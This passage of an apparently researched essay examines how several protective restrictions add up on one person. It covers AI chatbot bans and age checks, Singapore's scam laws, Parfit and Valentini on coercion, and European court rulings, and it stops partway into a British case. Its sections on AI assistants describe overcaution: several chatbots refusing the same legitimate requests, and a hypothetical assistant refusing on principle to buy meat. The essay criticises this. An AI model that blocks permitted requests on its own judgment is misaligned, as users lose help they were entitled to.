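| ChatGPT alert to a parent | Possible acute distress | The parent | None | No recall once sent |
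| ChatGPT alert to a trusted contact | Serious concern about self-harm | The user, then the contact | None | No recall once sent |
| OpenAI report to police | Imminent and credible risk to others | The police | None | No appeal described |
| ChatGPT's limits on details of past mass attacks | The topic | No one else | None | Apply whatever the user's age or reason |
| ChatGPT ban | Broken rules, a security concern or a missed identity check | The user, usually by email | None | Appeal, with no deadline for a reply |
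| Claude ban | Broken rules or an unsupported location | The user | 42,000 of 398,000 appeals succeeded | Appeal, with no deadline for a reply |

### One person, three services

Lena, a hypothetical student, is nineteen and lives in a US state with one of the new app-store laws. When her mother set up Lena's Apple account, she entered a birth year that makes Lena seventeen. The Claude app shuts her out. ChatGPT moves her into its teen version because she asks homework questions late at night. Lena sends Persona a selfie, and ChatGPT returns her to the adult version. She still can't use the Claude app, because the mistake is in Apple's record, and she may need her mother's help to correct it.

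Anthropic's use of the app stores' age records is a documented link between providers that passes on a restriction. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a step in which a reviewer checks what other companies have blocked. OpenAI uses Persona for age checks, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* names the same company as the one that checks Claude users' identity documents. Someone whose documents Persona could not read might therefore fail at both companies, which would be a correlated error in lifting restrictions rather than in imposing them.

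Lena still has an acceptable alternative. She has ChatGPT back, and the age block applies to Claude's mobile app. Her case is an irritation involving three parties and falls well short of coercion. It would be more serious if losing the account had also meant losing her phone number and email.

### What happened to Mark

Google locked a father named Mark out of his account over a medical photograph of his son and reported him, and the police obtained warrants for his Google data. In December 2021, ten months after the lockout, Mark learned by post that the police investigator had cleared him. He appealed to Google again and enclosed the police report, but Google refused to restore the account. It told Kashmir Hill, who reported the case in the New York Times in August 2022, that it stood by its decision.

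The police had authority only over the criminal question. Google controlled the account and did not treat the police's conclusion as binding. A second father, in Texas, had much the same experience, so Mark's case was not unique. Both cases show how far a person can come to depend on one company for many services, but they don't show how the actions of independent assistants combine.

Google had good reason to look for such pictures. Companies find known abuse images by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with a list, and they use AI classifiers to find unlisted ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports to the American clearing house for such material, 12,614 from fingerprints and 2,018 from a classifier. Mark's photographs were new, so only a classifier could have caught them, and that requires software to interpret a picture's content. Without classifiers,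 a company would miss newly made abuse images, which may show a child who is still in danger.

### How long five restrictions take to clear

Someone with several restrictions has to wait for more than one decision. Suppose, for example, that each system has a 50% chance of clearing a user on any given day, independently of the others. A single system then takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 days.

With five systems whose clearances last, the user waits for the slowest. After *n* days, any given system has cleared her with probability 1 − (½)ⁿ, and all five have with probability (1 − (½)ⁿ)⁵. The probability that all five have cleared her is 3 percent after one day, 24 percent after two and 51 percent after three. Her mean wait is about 3.8 days, which is the sum of the probabilities that she is still waiting after 0, 1, 2 and more days.

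Now suppose that clearances expire overnight and she needs all five on the same day. The chance of that on any given day is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, so the mean wait is 32 days. A reviewer who timed each system separately would still find an average wait of two days.

This is a good reason to make clearances last. OpenAI does this for age by no longer running its prediction on an account once the user has verified that account. At a bank that checks each new payment afresh, a clearance doesn't carry over to the next payment. The order of the steps also matters. If the user can't start on one system until another has cleared her, the five waits add up to 10 days. This was partly what happened to Seamus, because the age check required an ID and the ID required a better photograph.

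The calculation's least realistic assumption is that everyone has the same chance. If a check works for most people but gives one user only a 1 percent chance each day, she will wait 100 days on average for that system alone. A company that published only its average waiting time could easily overlook her.

### Appeals under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms challenge some of these decisions. Under Article 20, a platform that removes a user's content or suspends their account because the content was illegal or broke its terms must give the user at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. That body normally has 90 days to decide and charges the user little or nothing.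 The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but the body's decision does not bind either side, and the user can still go to court.

It is uncertain how much this helps someone locked out of a chatbot. The two articles apply to services that store users' material and distribute it to the public, and it is not obvious that a chatbot used for private conversations is one of these. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude that fall within the law. The teen version of ChatGPT is an even harder case, because guessing a user's age is different from finding that she posted something wrong. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, observes that the legal scope of a user's right to appeal is less clear outside the EU. Users there may have only the appeals that the company chooses to offer.

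Even where the law applies, each complaint concerns one platform's decision. A person restricted by three companies would have to make three complaints, and each company could truthfully reply that its own restriction was mild.

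## Scam laws that let authorities block a person's own payments

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 lets the police block a person's access to her own money at seven banks with a single order if she seems about to pay a scammer. They can do this even if she objects and nobody suspects her of a crime. A person under such an order deals with one authority instead of having to complain to several companies, and one decision can restore her access to all the accounts.

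### Victims who refuse warnings

Scam losses in Singapore reached a record S$1.1 billion (US$860 million) in 2024, according to the BBC's *Singapore police can now seize bank accounts to stop scams*. Sun (2025), the minister presenting the bill, told Parliament in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* that victims had made the transfers themselves in 86 percent of the scams reported in the first nine months of 2024, and that these scams accounted for 94 percent of the losses. Stronger login checks do little to stop such payments, and a warning helps only if the victim believes it.

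Some victims don't heed warnings. Sun described a 64-year-old woman who spent about two years sending money to a man she had met online. He claimed to be working on an oil rig and promised to marry her. The police and her family told her it was a scam, but she kept paying and lost about S$400,000. A 33-year-old man put S$200,000 into a fake investment and, after warnings from banks and the police, tried to borrow more from his parents. Neither the banks nor the police had the legal power to stop these payments.

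The argument for overriding such people is that their decision depends on a lie. The woman wanted to help a future husband who did not exist. Blocking her payment would have gone against her instruction but not her purpose. Asking her to confirm the payment is little protection, because scammers coach their victims on what to tell bank staff and may in effect control the victim's final decision.

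But the same argument could justify overriding almost anyone. Doreen's protests, for example, only strengthened her son's belief that she was ill. A partial safeguard is to require evidence that doesn't depend on how the person behaves, such as police records linking the payee's account to other scams. The Singapore Act partly does this, since the police must have reason to believe that the person is dealing with a scammer.

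### How a restriction order works

The Act calls the control a restriction order. Its text, in LawPlayer's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025), sets two conditions. An officer must have reason to believe that the person will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw money to hand over, or borrow for a scammer's benefit. The order must also be necessary to protect the person, given the time that the police, relatives or others need to reduce the risk. The government promises to use orders only as a last resort, after persuasion has failed, but those words are not in the Act.

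By default, the order goes to DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC, Maybank and Standard Chartered, which hold most consumer deposits. The police can add another bank if they suspect the person will pay the scammer from an account there. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), the order blocks outgoing transfers, the use of cash machines and all credit, including credit cards. It does not cover e-wallets, remittance companies or cryptocurrency exchanges.

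An order lasts up to 30 days. The police can cancel it early or extend it five times, by up to 30 days each time, so the maximum is 180 days. It then lapses, even if the person still intends to pay.

She applies to the police for money for daily living. They allow a fixed sum and require proof of need, such as a medical bill, for anything more. She or a joint account holder can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force during the appeal. The Commissioner can decide on documents alone, without a hearing, and the decision is final.

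The restriction is broader than the ministry wanted. Sun said the ministry would have preferred to exempt automatic bill payments and joint accounts that need every holder's consent for a transaction. The banks answered that their systems could not easily do either, so a restriction can cut off access to a shared account. The government was still discussing exemptions with the banks in January 2025, but by March 2026 it had decided not to make partial restrictions a priority.

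Sun expected five to ten orders a month, or 60 to 120 a year. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports only 18 in the Act's first year, which ended on 30 June 2026. Persuasion seems to work in most cases. In 2025, the police stopped 1,266 at-risk people whom financial institutions had referred to them over suspicious transfers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026).

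The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) covers the first 12 orders. By mid-February 2026, the police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, two had run for the maximum time, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for living expenses, and the police had approved it. An order is meant to allow time to persuade the victim, so the two that ran out are discouraging, but three completed orders are too few to judge by. An order can also succeed without changing the victim's mind, if the scammer gives up.

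### Who can lift an order

Only the police can order a block on a person's payments. One MP asked whether a trusted relative could freeze payments instead. Sun replied that the decision would stay with the police, though they might not issue an order if the victim agreed to let a sibling monitor her payments through a joint account.

The Act lets any police officer issue an order, but an internal police rule limits this power to the director of the Commercial Affairs Department, which investigates financial crime, or a deputy. The police could presumably change that rule without Parliament's approval. Even so, a person under an order, unlike Doreen, can find out what is restricting her, who can end it and when it must end. A single cancellation also lifts the restrictions at all seven banks, so she does not have to wait for each bank to clear her separately.

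An order is closer to a limited remedy for separate protective actions adding up than an example of it, because one authority decides on the whole restriction. The officer must consider "all other relevant circumstances", which could include a block on the person's phone, but the Act doesn't mention hardship or restrictions by other companies.

The police also have an older power to freeze accounts during investigations. In a later debate, the opposition MP Fadli Fawzi objected that this power has no maximum period and no appeal, so people must ask a court for money for food and rent (*Speech by Fadli Fawzi On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, 2026). The government answered that the police must report to a court within a year. Fadli Fawzi also said that the police's anti-scam command froze more than 15,000 accounts in 2025. The carefully limited restriction order therefore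 covers only a tiny share of the accounts that the police block.

### Objections and the government's replies

Hazel Poa, another opposition MP, supported the bill but argued that account holders have the right to decide how to use their money. Poa (2025), in *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, proposed letting them opt out in person, after counselling and a 30-day wait. Sun replied that the time limit already respected their autonomy, because the police could not "handhold the victim indefinitely" and responsibility would pass to the individual once the order expired.

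Both proposals therefore eventually let an adult make the bad choice. They differ on whether she should wait one month or up to six, and on who decides when the wait ends. Poa's version is better for someone the police have misjudged, because she could get out of the restriction without convincing them. It is worse for a real victim, because a scammer who has kept up a romance for two years can easily wait another month.

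Poa also feared that blocking payments could drive someone in love with a scammer to despair, and wanted the police to consult a social worker before issuing an order. Sun rejected this because it would take time, but said that victims could ask to speak to a specially trained officer.

When another MP asked how quickly the police could unblock an account after a mistake, Sun said the aim was "hours, not days". The published counts of orders don't show how many were mistaken. With 18 orders in a year, even an error rate of 10 percent would affect only about two people, but they could find it hard to prove the mistake. Sun suggested that a person might appeal with proof that the other party is legitimate, but few people could prove that about a partner they had met online.

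The police decide the appeal themselves. Sun argued that sending it to the Commissioner allows a quick decision and avoids a conflict of interest, because a more junior officer approves the original order. In 2026, another MP asked for an independent appeal channel for a newer set of orders. Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, replied for the government that appeals needed careful design because scammers would coach people to win them. This is a reason to examine appeals closely, but a judge could do that too. Singapore already lets people challenge website-blocking orders before a tribunal consisting of a judge or magistrate, which is a more independent appeal than it gives a person who cannot use her bank account.

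### Where AI raises the alarm

A police officer decides on each restriction order, but a bank's software can be the first to flag a case. Banks in Singapore monitor payments in real time, and since October 2025 the major ones have had rules to hold or block transfers that drain most of a large balance. The central bank is also testing AI models trained on data from several banks and public bodies. Such a model could detect scams that no single bank could detect from its own data, but it could also lead several banks to make the same mistake.

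AI has more authority over websites. A law that Parliament passed in September 2026 lets a computer program issue orders against online scam content by itself, with the head of a public agency responsible for it. To show that such orders are accurate, Goh noted that the police had received only six requests for reconsideration after more than 70,000 orders to block websites in 2026. This is weak evidence, because scammers rarely appeal and the owner of a harmless site may not realise the police have blocked it.

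### Separate duties for separate firms

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed on 13 February 2025, instead requires businesses in designated sectors to take specified measures against scams, according to the law firm Dundas Lawyers. The government intends these sectors to include banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. A bank may hold a customer's payment while her phone company blocks a number and a platform suspends her account. Each firm is responsible for its own measures, so none of them has the job of assessing the combined effect on her.

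The British rule that lets payment firms delay suspicious payments is even narrower. Doreen's bank could fully comply with it without learning that her phone was rejecting the bank's calls.

Singapore is now moving part of the way towards separate decisions. The law of September 2026 passed unanimously, according to AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities* (2026). It mainly targets "mules", people whose accounts scammers use, although scammers deceive some of them too. Under the text in the Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), a minister decides when the law takes effect. The law lets the police, on suspicion alone, order a company to disable a bank, phone or online account for 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more. On the same basis, they can order a company to limit its services to a person for up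 to three years.

Goh explained that the police could use these powers to share information about suspicious accounts with other companies. Those companies can then look for connected accounts and block them on their own initiative. In a trial with banks, each account the police shared led to the discovery of about one more.

Suppose the police wrongly suspect a student's bank account and have it disabled. They pass her details to her phone company and an online marketplace, which both block her too. When the police discover the mistake, they cancel their order and she regains access to her bank account, but the other two blocks can remain. Goh confirmed that a company that acts on its own initiative decides for itself whether to reinstate the customer. One suspicion has thus led three companies to restrict her, and no single decision can lift all three restrictions. Goh promised to work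 with companies to correct such errors quickly.

The new law lets the police see some of the combined restrictions on a person. When they order a company to limit one service, they can ask whether it has restricted the same person's other services. But they don't have to ask, and the answer covers only that company. They may generally use that information only to prevent or detect scams, not to relieve hardship.

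Guaranteeing minimum access to banking may help more, because it works without anyone adding up the restrictions on a person. When the police limit someone's banking under the new law, that person can still use a bank counter and receive wages. From October 2026, Singapore's local banks were also due to offer a basic account to nearly every citizen or permanent resident whose account a bank had closed. Fadli Fawzi wanted the state to go further and automatically release modest sums from frozen accounts. These measures protect households better than businesses. *Speech by He Ting Ru on Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) warned that a blocked account could bring a small firm to a halt and leave its staff unpaid.

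### What a firm risks by blocking or not blocking

Most of these rules make it safer for a firm to restrict a customer than to leave her alone.

| Rule | Time limit | If the firm fails to act | If the firm restricts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore restriction order | 180 days | Fine of up to S$3,000 | No liability if it took reasonable care |
| Singapore order to disable an account | 60 days | Fine of up to S$1 million, or more if the offence continues | No liability if it took reasonable care |
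| Singapore firm's own block, based on police information | 30 days | No penalty for declining to block | No liability for losses if it took reasonable care |
| British payment delay | 72 hours | May have to reimburse a fraud victim | Interest and late fees |
| Australian framework | 28 days of legal protection | Penalties that can exceed A$50 million | No civil liability if the step was proportionate and the firm promptly reverses a mistake |

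Britain's reimbursement rules can give banks a strong incentive to hold payments. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The sender's bank would therefore lose £2,000 on a fraudulent payment of £4,000. If holding and checking a £4,000 payment costs the bank £20 and always exposes fraud, the bank saves money whenever the chance of fraud is above 1 percent, since 1 percent of £2,000 is £20. Of the payments at that threshold, 99 in 100 would be genuine. The law prevents holds on that scale by requiring reasonable grounds for suspicion, and a bank that annoyed so many customers would also lose some of them. But the bank's calculation includes hardly any of the customer's own loss, such as a missed deposit on a flat.

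Singapore's legal protection for a company's voluntary blocks ends after 30 days, which gives the company some reason to review them. Goh added that regulators could act against a company that abused the power. Australia's rule goes further, protecting a firm only if it promptly lifts a restriction once it learns there was no scam.

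## Whether restrictions with no single author count as coercion

Most of the leading philosophical accounts of coercion require someone who coerces. A Singaporean under a restriction order can trace it to the police, but Doreen can't trace her restrictions to any single person or assistant. Five assistants and a worried son left her stuck, though nobody decided that she should be.

### Accounts that require a coercer

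Much of the modern debate starts from an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another if six conditions hold:

1. He aims to keep her from doing something.
2. He communicates a claim to her.
3. The claim indicates that if she does it, he will make doing it less attractive to her than not doing it.
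4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She doesn't do the thing.
6. Part of her reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

A mugger who demands "your money or your life" meets all six of Nozick's conditions if his victim hands over her money. Doreen's car meets hardly any of them, because it made driving impossible rather than attaching a penalty to it, and Nozick's analysis doesn't cover direct prevention.

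The bank comes closer to coercion when it tells Doreen to bring identification to a branch or the money will stay where it is. Whether this is a threat depends on the baseline, the situation we compare it with. A threat leaves a person worse off than the baseline, and an offer does not. Doreen is worse off than she expected to be that morning, but probably no worse off than she was entitled to be, because British law lets a bank delay a payment it reasonably suspects.

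Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) uses the baseline of entitlement. For Wertheimer, a coercer must threaten to make someone worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights, and she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Doreen may have had no reasonable choice left by the afternoon, but only because of all the restrictions together. The wrongful threat has to come from someone in particular, and each company stayed within its rights. On this account, a series of permitted steps therefore can't be coercion unless Doreen also has a right against the combination, as people do when a state's restrictions add up to a loss of liberty.

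A baseline of what usually happens has a different weakness, which is that a new restriction counts for less the more restrictions a person is used to. Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him regularly and one day proposes to spare him if he does a certain thing. Compared with the slave's normal day this is an offer, although it is plainly a threat. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the victim would prefer when what is expected differs from what is morally required. Without a correction like this, a customer whose bank wrongly held her payments every week would count as no worse off after one more hold.

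Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, returns to an older tradition that treats imprisonment as a model case. On this view, a coercer is a powerful agent who uses a large difference in power to broadly limit what someone else can do, by disabling her or threatening to. This fits Doreen's day better because blocking counts even without a threat. Anderson also extends the idea from physical force to exclusion from banking and credit, and notes that this power is greater when few institutions hold it, especially when they act in concert.

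Singapore's restriction order fits that description closely. Anderson could call it coercion without first deciding whether it is justified, since he thinks we can usually recognise coercion before we judge it. Doreen's case fits less well. Anderson treats coercion as an agent's intentional act, and he requires the power involved to constrain a person broadly. Her bank held one payment and her car blocked one trip. These restrictions were broad only when combined, and no one intended the combined effect.

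The philosopher Gideon Yaffe, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps explain why intention matters. He observes that coercers track whether their victims comply and, within limits, will use whatever consequence makes them do so. Singapore's police can do something similar by adding another bank to an order. If Doreen had ordered a taxi, none of her assistants would have looked for a way to stop it. Her son might have, because only he had both alerts and a view about where she should be.

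One could also say that circumstances forced Doreen, even if no one coerced her. For Serena Olsaretti, a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, and a market can leave her without one just as a gunman can. Even this is uncertain in Doreen's case. At 12:20 she was on her way to the bus, and the branch was open until three. She turned back because her son asked her to. Whether she had an acceptable alternative depends on how bad it would have been for her to refuse a worried son who had evidence that she was ill.

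### A system of rules as the coercer

Coercion without a single coercer is an old idea. John Stuart Mill wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion", which no one person controls. Valentini's *Coercion and (Global) Justice* develops a precise version of the idea for world trade, where farm subsidies in rich countries can ruin farmers in poor ones without anyone threatening them.

Valentini first drops the requirement that coercion be intentional. In *interactional coercion*, one agent places nontrivial constraints on another's freedom that the first could have foreseen and avoided. The constraints are judged against how free the other person would have been without the intervention. A chief executive who dismisses half the workforce coerces them in this sense and owes them an explanation, though he may have a good one. Someone who locks the front door without knowing that her flatmate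 has forgotten her keys does not coerce the flatmate and owes her no explanation.

Doreen's bank knew that the hold would stop her from paying, so in that respect it resembles the chief executive. With the missed calls, it is more like the person who locked the door. But a bank that rings thousands of customers has reason to know that some of them filter their calls, as American banks' complaints about call-blocking show. It can't claim to be surprised by missed calls, just as someone who locks the door can't claim to be surprised if their flatmate forgets her keys every week.

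*Systemic coercion* needs no coercing agent. A system of rules is coercive if it foreseeably and avoidably places more than trivial constraints on some people's freedom, compared with their freedom without that system. Valentini counts customs, markets and other stable patterns of interaction as systems of rules, along with formal institutions. One example is a society in which no law requires racial discrimination but prejudice and custom still keep one group out of good schools and jobs. Everyone who sustains the rules by following them bears responsibility. Those who can't avoid taking part can still owe compensation, but they don't deserve blame if they do what they reasonably can to put things right.

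Doreen's five products resemble such a system in that each follows rules and some of their interactions recur. For example, the same failure can happen wherever a bank rings from an unknown number and a phone rejects unknown callers. But nobody upholds these five products as a set, and her neighbour will own a different five. If any collection of rule-following things in one person's life were a system, a bus timetable and a shop's opening hours would be one too.

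A larger arrangement is a better candidate for a coercive system. Lawmakers have made it cheaper for firms to restrict a customer wrongly than to miss a fraud. Banks check identity by phone, while phone makers help people avoid calls. No one has a duty to look at the combined effect. Legislators, companies and customers all keep this arrangement going and could change it, which makes it a system in Valentini's sense. What happened to Doreen that day is one of its results.

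However, a system can easily count as coercive, because it is enough that some people would be freer under a plausible alternative. Valentini accepts that a democracy therefore coerces a would-be dictator, and by the same reasoning fraud checks coerce fraudsters. Valentini replies that calling a system coercive does not mean it is unjust, only that the people it constrains can demand a justification. Doreen can therefore ask why the arrangement treats her as it does. A scammer can ask too, but restrictions on scammers are much easier to justify.

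### When an AI's constraints coerce its user

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether experts or the people affected should decide what an AI may do. One argument for involving the people affected is that an AI's constraints might otherwise coerce its users. Suppose a personal AI assistant refuses on principle to buy meat. If this is coercion, they argue, the main coercer is the person or organisation that set the constraint, and the AI is only the means. They compare this to an abusive relationship in which one partner limits what the other can do with her bank account.

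But a refusal alone is not coercion. If the user can easily switch to another AI or buy the meat herself, she is no more coerced than a shopper whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. It would be different if the assistant were the standard way to shop, by law or in practice, so that she could get meat only with great difficulty. Steingrüber and Baum therefore suggest keeping several AIs with different constraints available for every purpose. They want safeguards against monopoly and AI systems that are "too uniformly aligned".

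Considered separately, none of Doreen's assistants seems to coerce her, because none is a monopoly and each leaves her another way to get what she wants. But whether she has another way depends on the other assistants, as the call filter showed. On this account, a restriction can therefore become coercive without its maker changing anything, because another company has closed the alternative. Steingrüber and Baum consider one AI at a time, so they don't say whether the first maker would then be a coercer. Valentini's foreseeability requirement suggests that it would be one only if it could have foreseen this.

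Competition is also a weaker remedy here than in the example of the meat. Doreen already had several suppliers, and a choice of banks would have helped her only if she could have switched before five o'clock. Having several suppliers also gives a user no real choice if they all share the same constraints, because they will refuse the same legitimate requests. The audit of four chatbots showed that they are not yet so uniform.

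### Acts that do harm together

Even if nobody coerced Doreen, somebody may have wronged her. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers, each with his own victim. Each turns his victim's switch a thousand times. No single turn is noticeable to the victim, but by the end he is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts just as wrongly as before. An act that harms no one by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

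Doreen's case is almost the reverse of the torturers' case. No single torturer makes a noticeable difference, but several of her assistants each made a decisive one. Without the hold, there would have been nothing to confirm. Without the filter, the bank's first call would have released the money. If the car had started, she could have reached the branch with hours to spare. Under a simpler principle of Parfit's, an act harms someone if she would have suffered less harm without it. The hold, the filter and the block on starting the car therefore each harmed her, and we don't need to appeal to the set of acts as a whole.

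Restrictions need to be considered together when they duplicate one another. Suppose a bank and a phone company both wrongly block a student who needs both services to pay online. If only one of them lifts its block, she still can't pay, so each can truthfully say that its own block makes no difference. Parfit gives the example of two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither made a difference, but together they killed him. Parfit says the group that does the harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. For the student, that group is the bank and the phone company.

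Parfit raises a serious objection to this principle. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. Each person should do what has the best expected results, given what he has reason to believe, including about other people's actions. A group makes no decision beyond those of its members, and if every member is blameless, there is nobody to blame. The objection matters in practice because telling the phone company that it belongs to a harmful set doesn't tell it what to change.

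The makers still face a demanding standard under the later view, because it is based on what a person ought to believe, and unreasonable ignorance is no excuse. The 1984 book also warns against ignoring small risks that one takes many times. Engineers who disregarded every one-in-a-million fault in a nuclear reactor would soon cause a catastrophe, because reactors have many parts and run every day. If a bank holds 200,000 payments a year, and one hold in a thousand leaves a customer stranded because of another company's product, the bank strands 200 people a year even though each hold looks safe.

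The principle behind the torturers also requires each person to know that people will suffer if enough of them act this way, and to believe that enough of them will. Doreen's bank could meet something like this condition without knowing how her phone was set up. It needed to know that a common phone feature stops its calls, that a missed call leads to a stricter check under its own rules, and that some customers can't get to a branch in time. It could have learned most of this from its own records. The carmaker would have to know that drivers are sometimes dealing with an emergency that other systems have caused, and that its software can mistake their stress for fatigue. The watchmaker has even less information, since it can't learn anything about a bank transfer from a high pulse. Until someone studies such combinations and publishes the results, the principle applies much more clearly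 to the bank than to the watchmaker.

A maker that can't find out what a customer's other assistants are doing still has to choose. Parfit's draft describes ten miners trapped by rising water in one of two shafts, when rescuers have no time to find out which. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the opposite, and closing the third saves nine either way. If both shafts are equally likely, the first two gates each save five on average, so closing the third is right, even though one of the others would have saved all ten. Similarly, a bank that doesn't know which customers filter their calls should prefer a check that works for nearly everyone, even if some other check would have been quicker for any particular customer.

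### Coercion or misfortune

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probably the most common view is that coercion is wrong unless something justifies it. On that view, somebody owes Doreen a justification if the combined effect on her was coercion, but not if it was a misfortune, like a flood that closes the road to the branch. The task after a misfortune is to make such days less common.

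There is a good case for calling Doreen's situation misfortune rather than coercion. Nobody wanted her to be stuck, and nothing would have pursued her if she had found a way around the restrictions. Better engineering would also solve much of the problem. For example, the bank could have confirmed the payment in the app if it had known that its calls weren't getting through. It is also hard to see who would justify the restrictions' combined effect, since each company can justify its own step without justifying the whole. Letting the public decide on each product's constraints, as democratic approaches to AI might, wouldn't help if people voted on one product at a time, because they could approve all five and still leave Doreen stuck.

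One reason to call it coercion is that people wrote the rules. A bank that decides how many payments to hold, and bears almost none of the customer's loss when it is wrong, is not much like a flood. An engineer would consider it a success if the bank cut the number of stranded customers from 200 a year to 20, but that would do nothing for the remaining 20, who could still ask for an explanation and a way out, and perhaps for compensation. Protective restrictions can be especially hard to justify to the person concerned because they are usually imposed for her own good, which Mill denied is ever enough to justify compelling someone. Scam victims are a harder case for Mill because their decisions rest on a lie, but Doreen's did not, since both her sister and the flat were real.

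The better description may depend on what the companies have learned. The first time a hold and a call filter trap a customer, "misfortune" seems the right word. Once a bank knows how this happens and has an easy way to prevent it, the harm is foreseeable and avoidable, which is all Valentini requires. A complaint from Doreen wouldn't get her sister the flat, but after receiving it the bank couldn't claim ignorance if the same thing happened to another customer.

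## How courts judge many restrictions taken together

Judges in Europe have had to decide whether many restrictions that a state places on someone can together amount to detention, even if none of them does alone. This is similar to asking whether separate restrictions can add up to coercion.

The main rule, Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, gives everyone a right to liberty. A state can deprive a person of it only in six kinds of case, such as imprisonment after a conviction, arrest on suspicion of a crime or the detention of someone "of unsound mind". Courts interpret these exceptions narrowly. Anyone detained can also ask a court to decide quickly whether the detention is lawful.

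Milder restrictions on movement come under a weaker provision, Article 2 of Protocol No. 4, which Britain has not ratified. It allows a state to limit movement for broad purposes such as preventing crime or protecting health, if the limits have a legal basis and are necessary. So it matters a great deal whether a court calls a set of measures a restriction or a deprivation, although the European Court of Human Rights accepts that the two differ only in "degree or intensity".

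### Two Italians under special supervision

The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Guzzardi v. Italy* (1980). Michele Guzzardi, whom the police suspected of belonging to the mafia, had spent two years in jail awaiting trial for a kidnapping, the longest Italian law allowed. On the day the limit expired in February 1975, police took him to Asinara, an island off Sardinia, where a court had ordered him to live under special supervision.

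Guzzardi could walk around an unfenced area of 2.5 square kilometres on an island where a prison occupied about nine-tenths of the land. He had to stay indoors from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., report to the authorities twice a day and tell them in advance whom he wanted to telephone. He needed permission to visit Sardinia or the mainland, and could go only under police escort. Apart from his family, he lived mainly among police officers and other men under the same kind of order. These conditions lasted more than sixteen months. Italy replied that his wife and son had lived with him for fourteen of those months, that nobody read his letters and that he could come and go as he liked by day.

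Some of the rules also worked against each other. The order required Guzzardi to look for work and to avoid convicted criminals under supervision. But the only firm that offered jobs hired four of the supervised men in 1975, and his neighbours were the people he had to avoid. He wrote to a magistrate to confess that he had tried to follow these rules but had broken them, and nobody acted on the letter.

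The Court held that no single factor amounted to a deprivation of liberty, but that "cumulatively and in combination" the factors raised the question of whether there had been one. By eleven votes to seven, it found that, on balance, Italy had deprived Guzzardi of his liberty. Italy then had to show that one of the six permitted exceptions applied, and none covered a man whom the authorities merely thought dangerous. Italy relied on the exception for vagrants, and its representative had earlier called Guzzardi "a monied vagrant", but the judges unanimously rejected this argument.

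In July 1976 an Italian court moved Guzzardi from a corner of a prison island to Force, a district on the mainland, and left the rest of the order, including the curfew, in place. He complained again, and the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Court, found only a restriction on movement. Comparing the two complaints is almost a controlled experiment, because the main difference was where he had to live.

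Angelo de Tommaso's case confirmed how much the place had mattered. In 2008 a court in Bari used the same 1956 law to put him under special supervision for two years. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of De Tommaso v. Italy* (2017), he had to live in his home town, stay in from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., report to the police once a week and keep away from bars and public meetings. He could not use a mobile phone, which was stricter than Guzzardi's duty to give notice of his calls. An appeal court cancelled the order after 221 days because it found no evidence that he was still dangerous. It also pointed out that a younger man with the same name was responsible for two supposed breaches of supervision.

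The European Court of Human Rights found no deprivation of liberty. De Tommaso could go out all day, see people and lead a social life, and he had never asked for permission to travel. But he won under the weaker provision, which Italy had by then ratified, and received €5,000. The court's Registry explains in its summary, *De Tommaso v. Italy* (2017), that the Italian law was too vague about whom it covered and what it required, since it told people to "lead an honest and law-abiding life".

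In a partial dissent reproduced by Lexploria, Judge Kūris accepted the principle of weighing measures together but denied that the majority had done so. The criticism has some merit. The majority asked whether the night curfew was equivalent to house arrest and compared the case with earlier ones, but in its reasoning on Article 5 it didn't discuss what the phone ban added to the curfew.

### Two British rulings on one day

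On 31 October 2007 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, decided two cases about control orders, which let the Home Secretary restrict people suspected of involvement in terrorism without prosecuting them. The first, *Secretary of State for the Home Department v JJ and others*, concerned six men under an 18-hour curfew with tight limits on their social contacts. The judges found that the orders deprived the men of their liberty, though a law-report entry for the case lists two of the five judges as dissenting.

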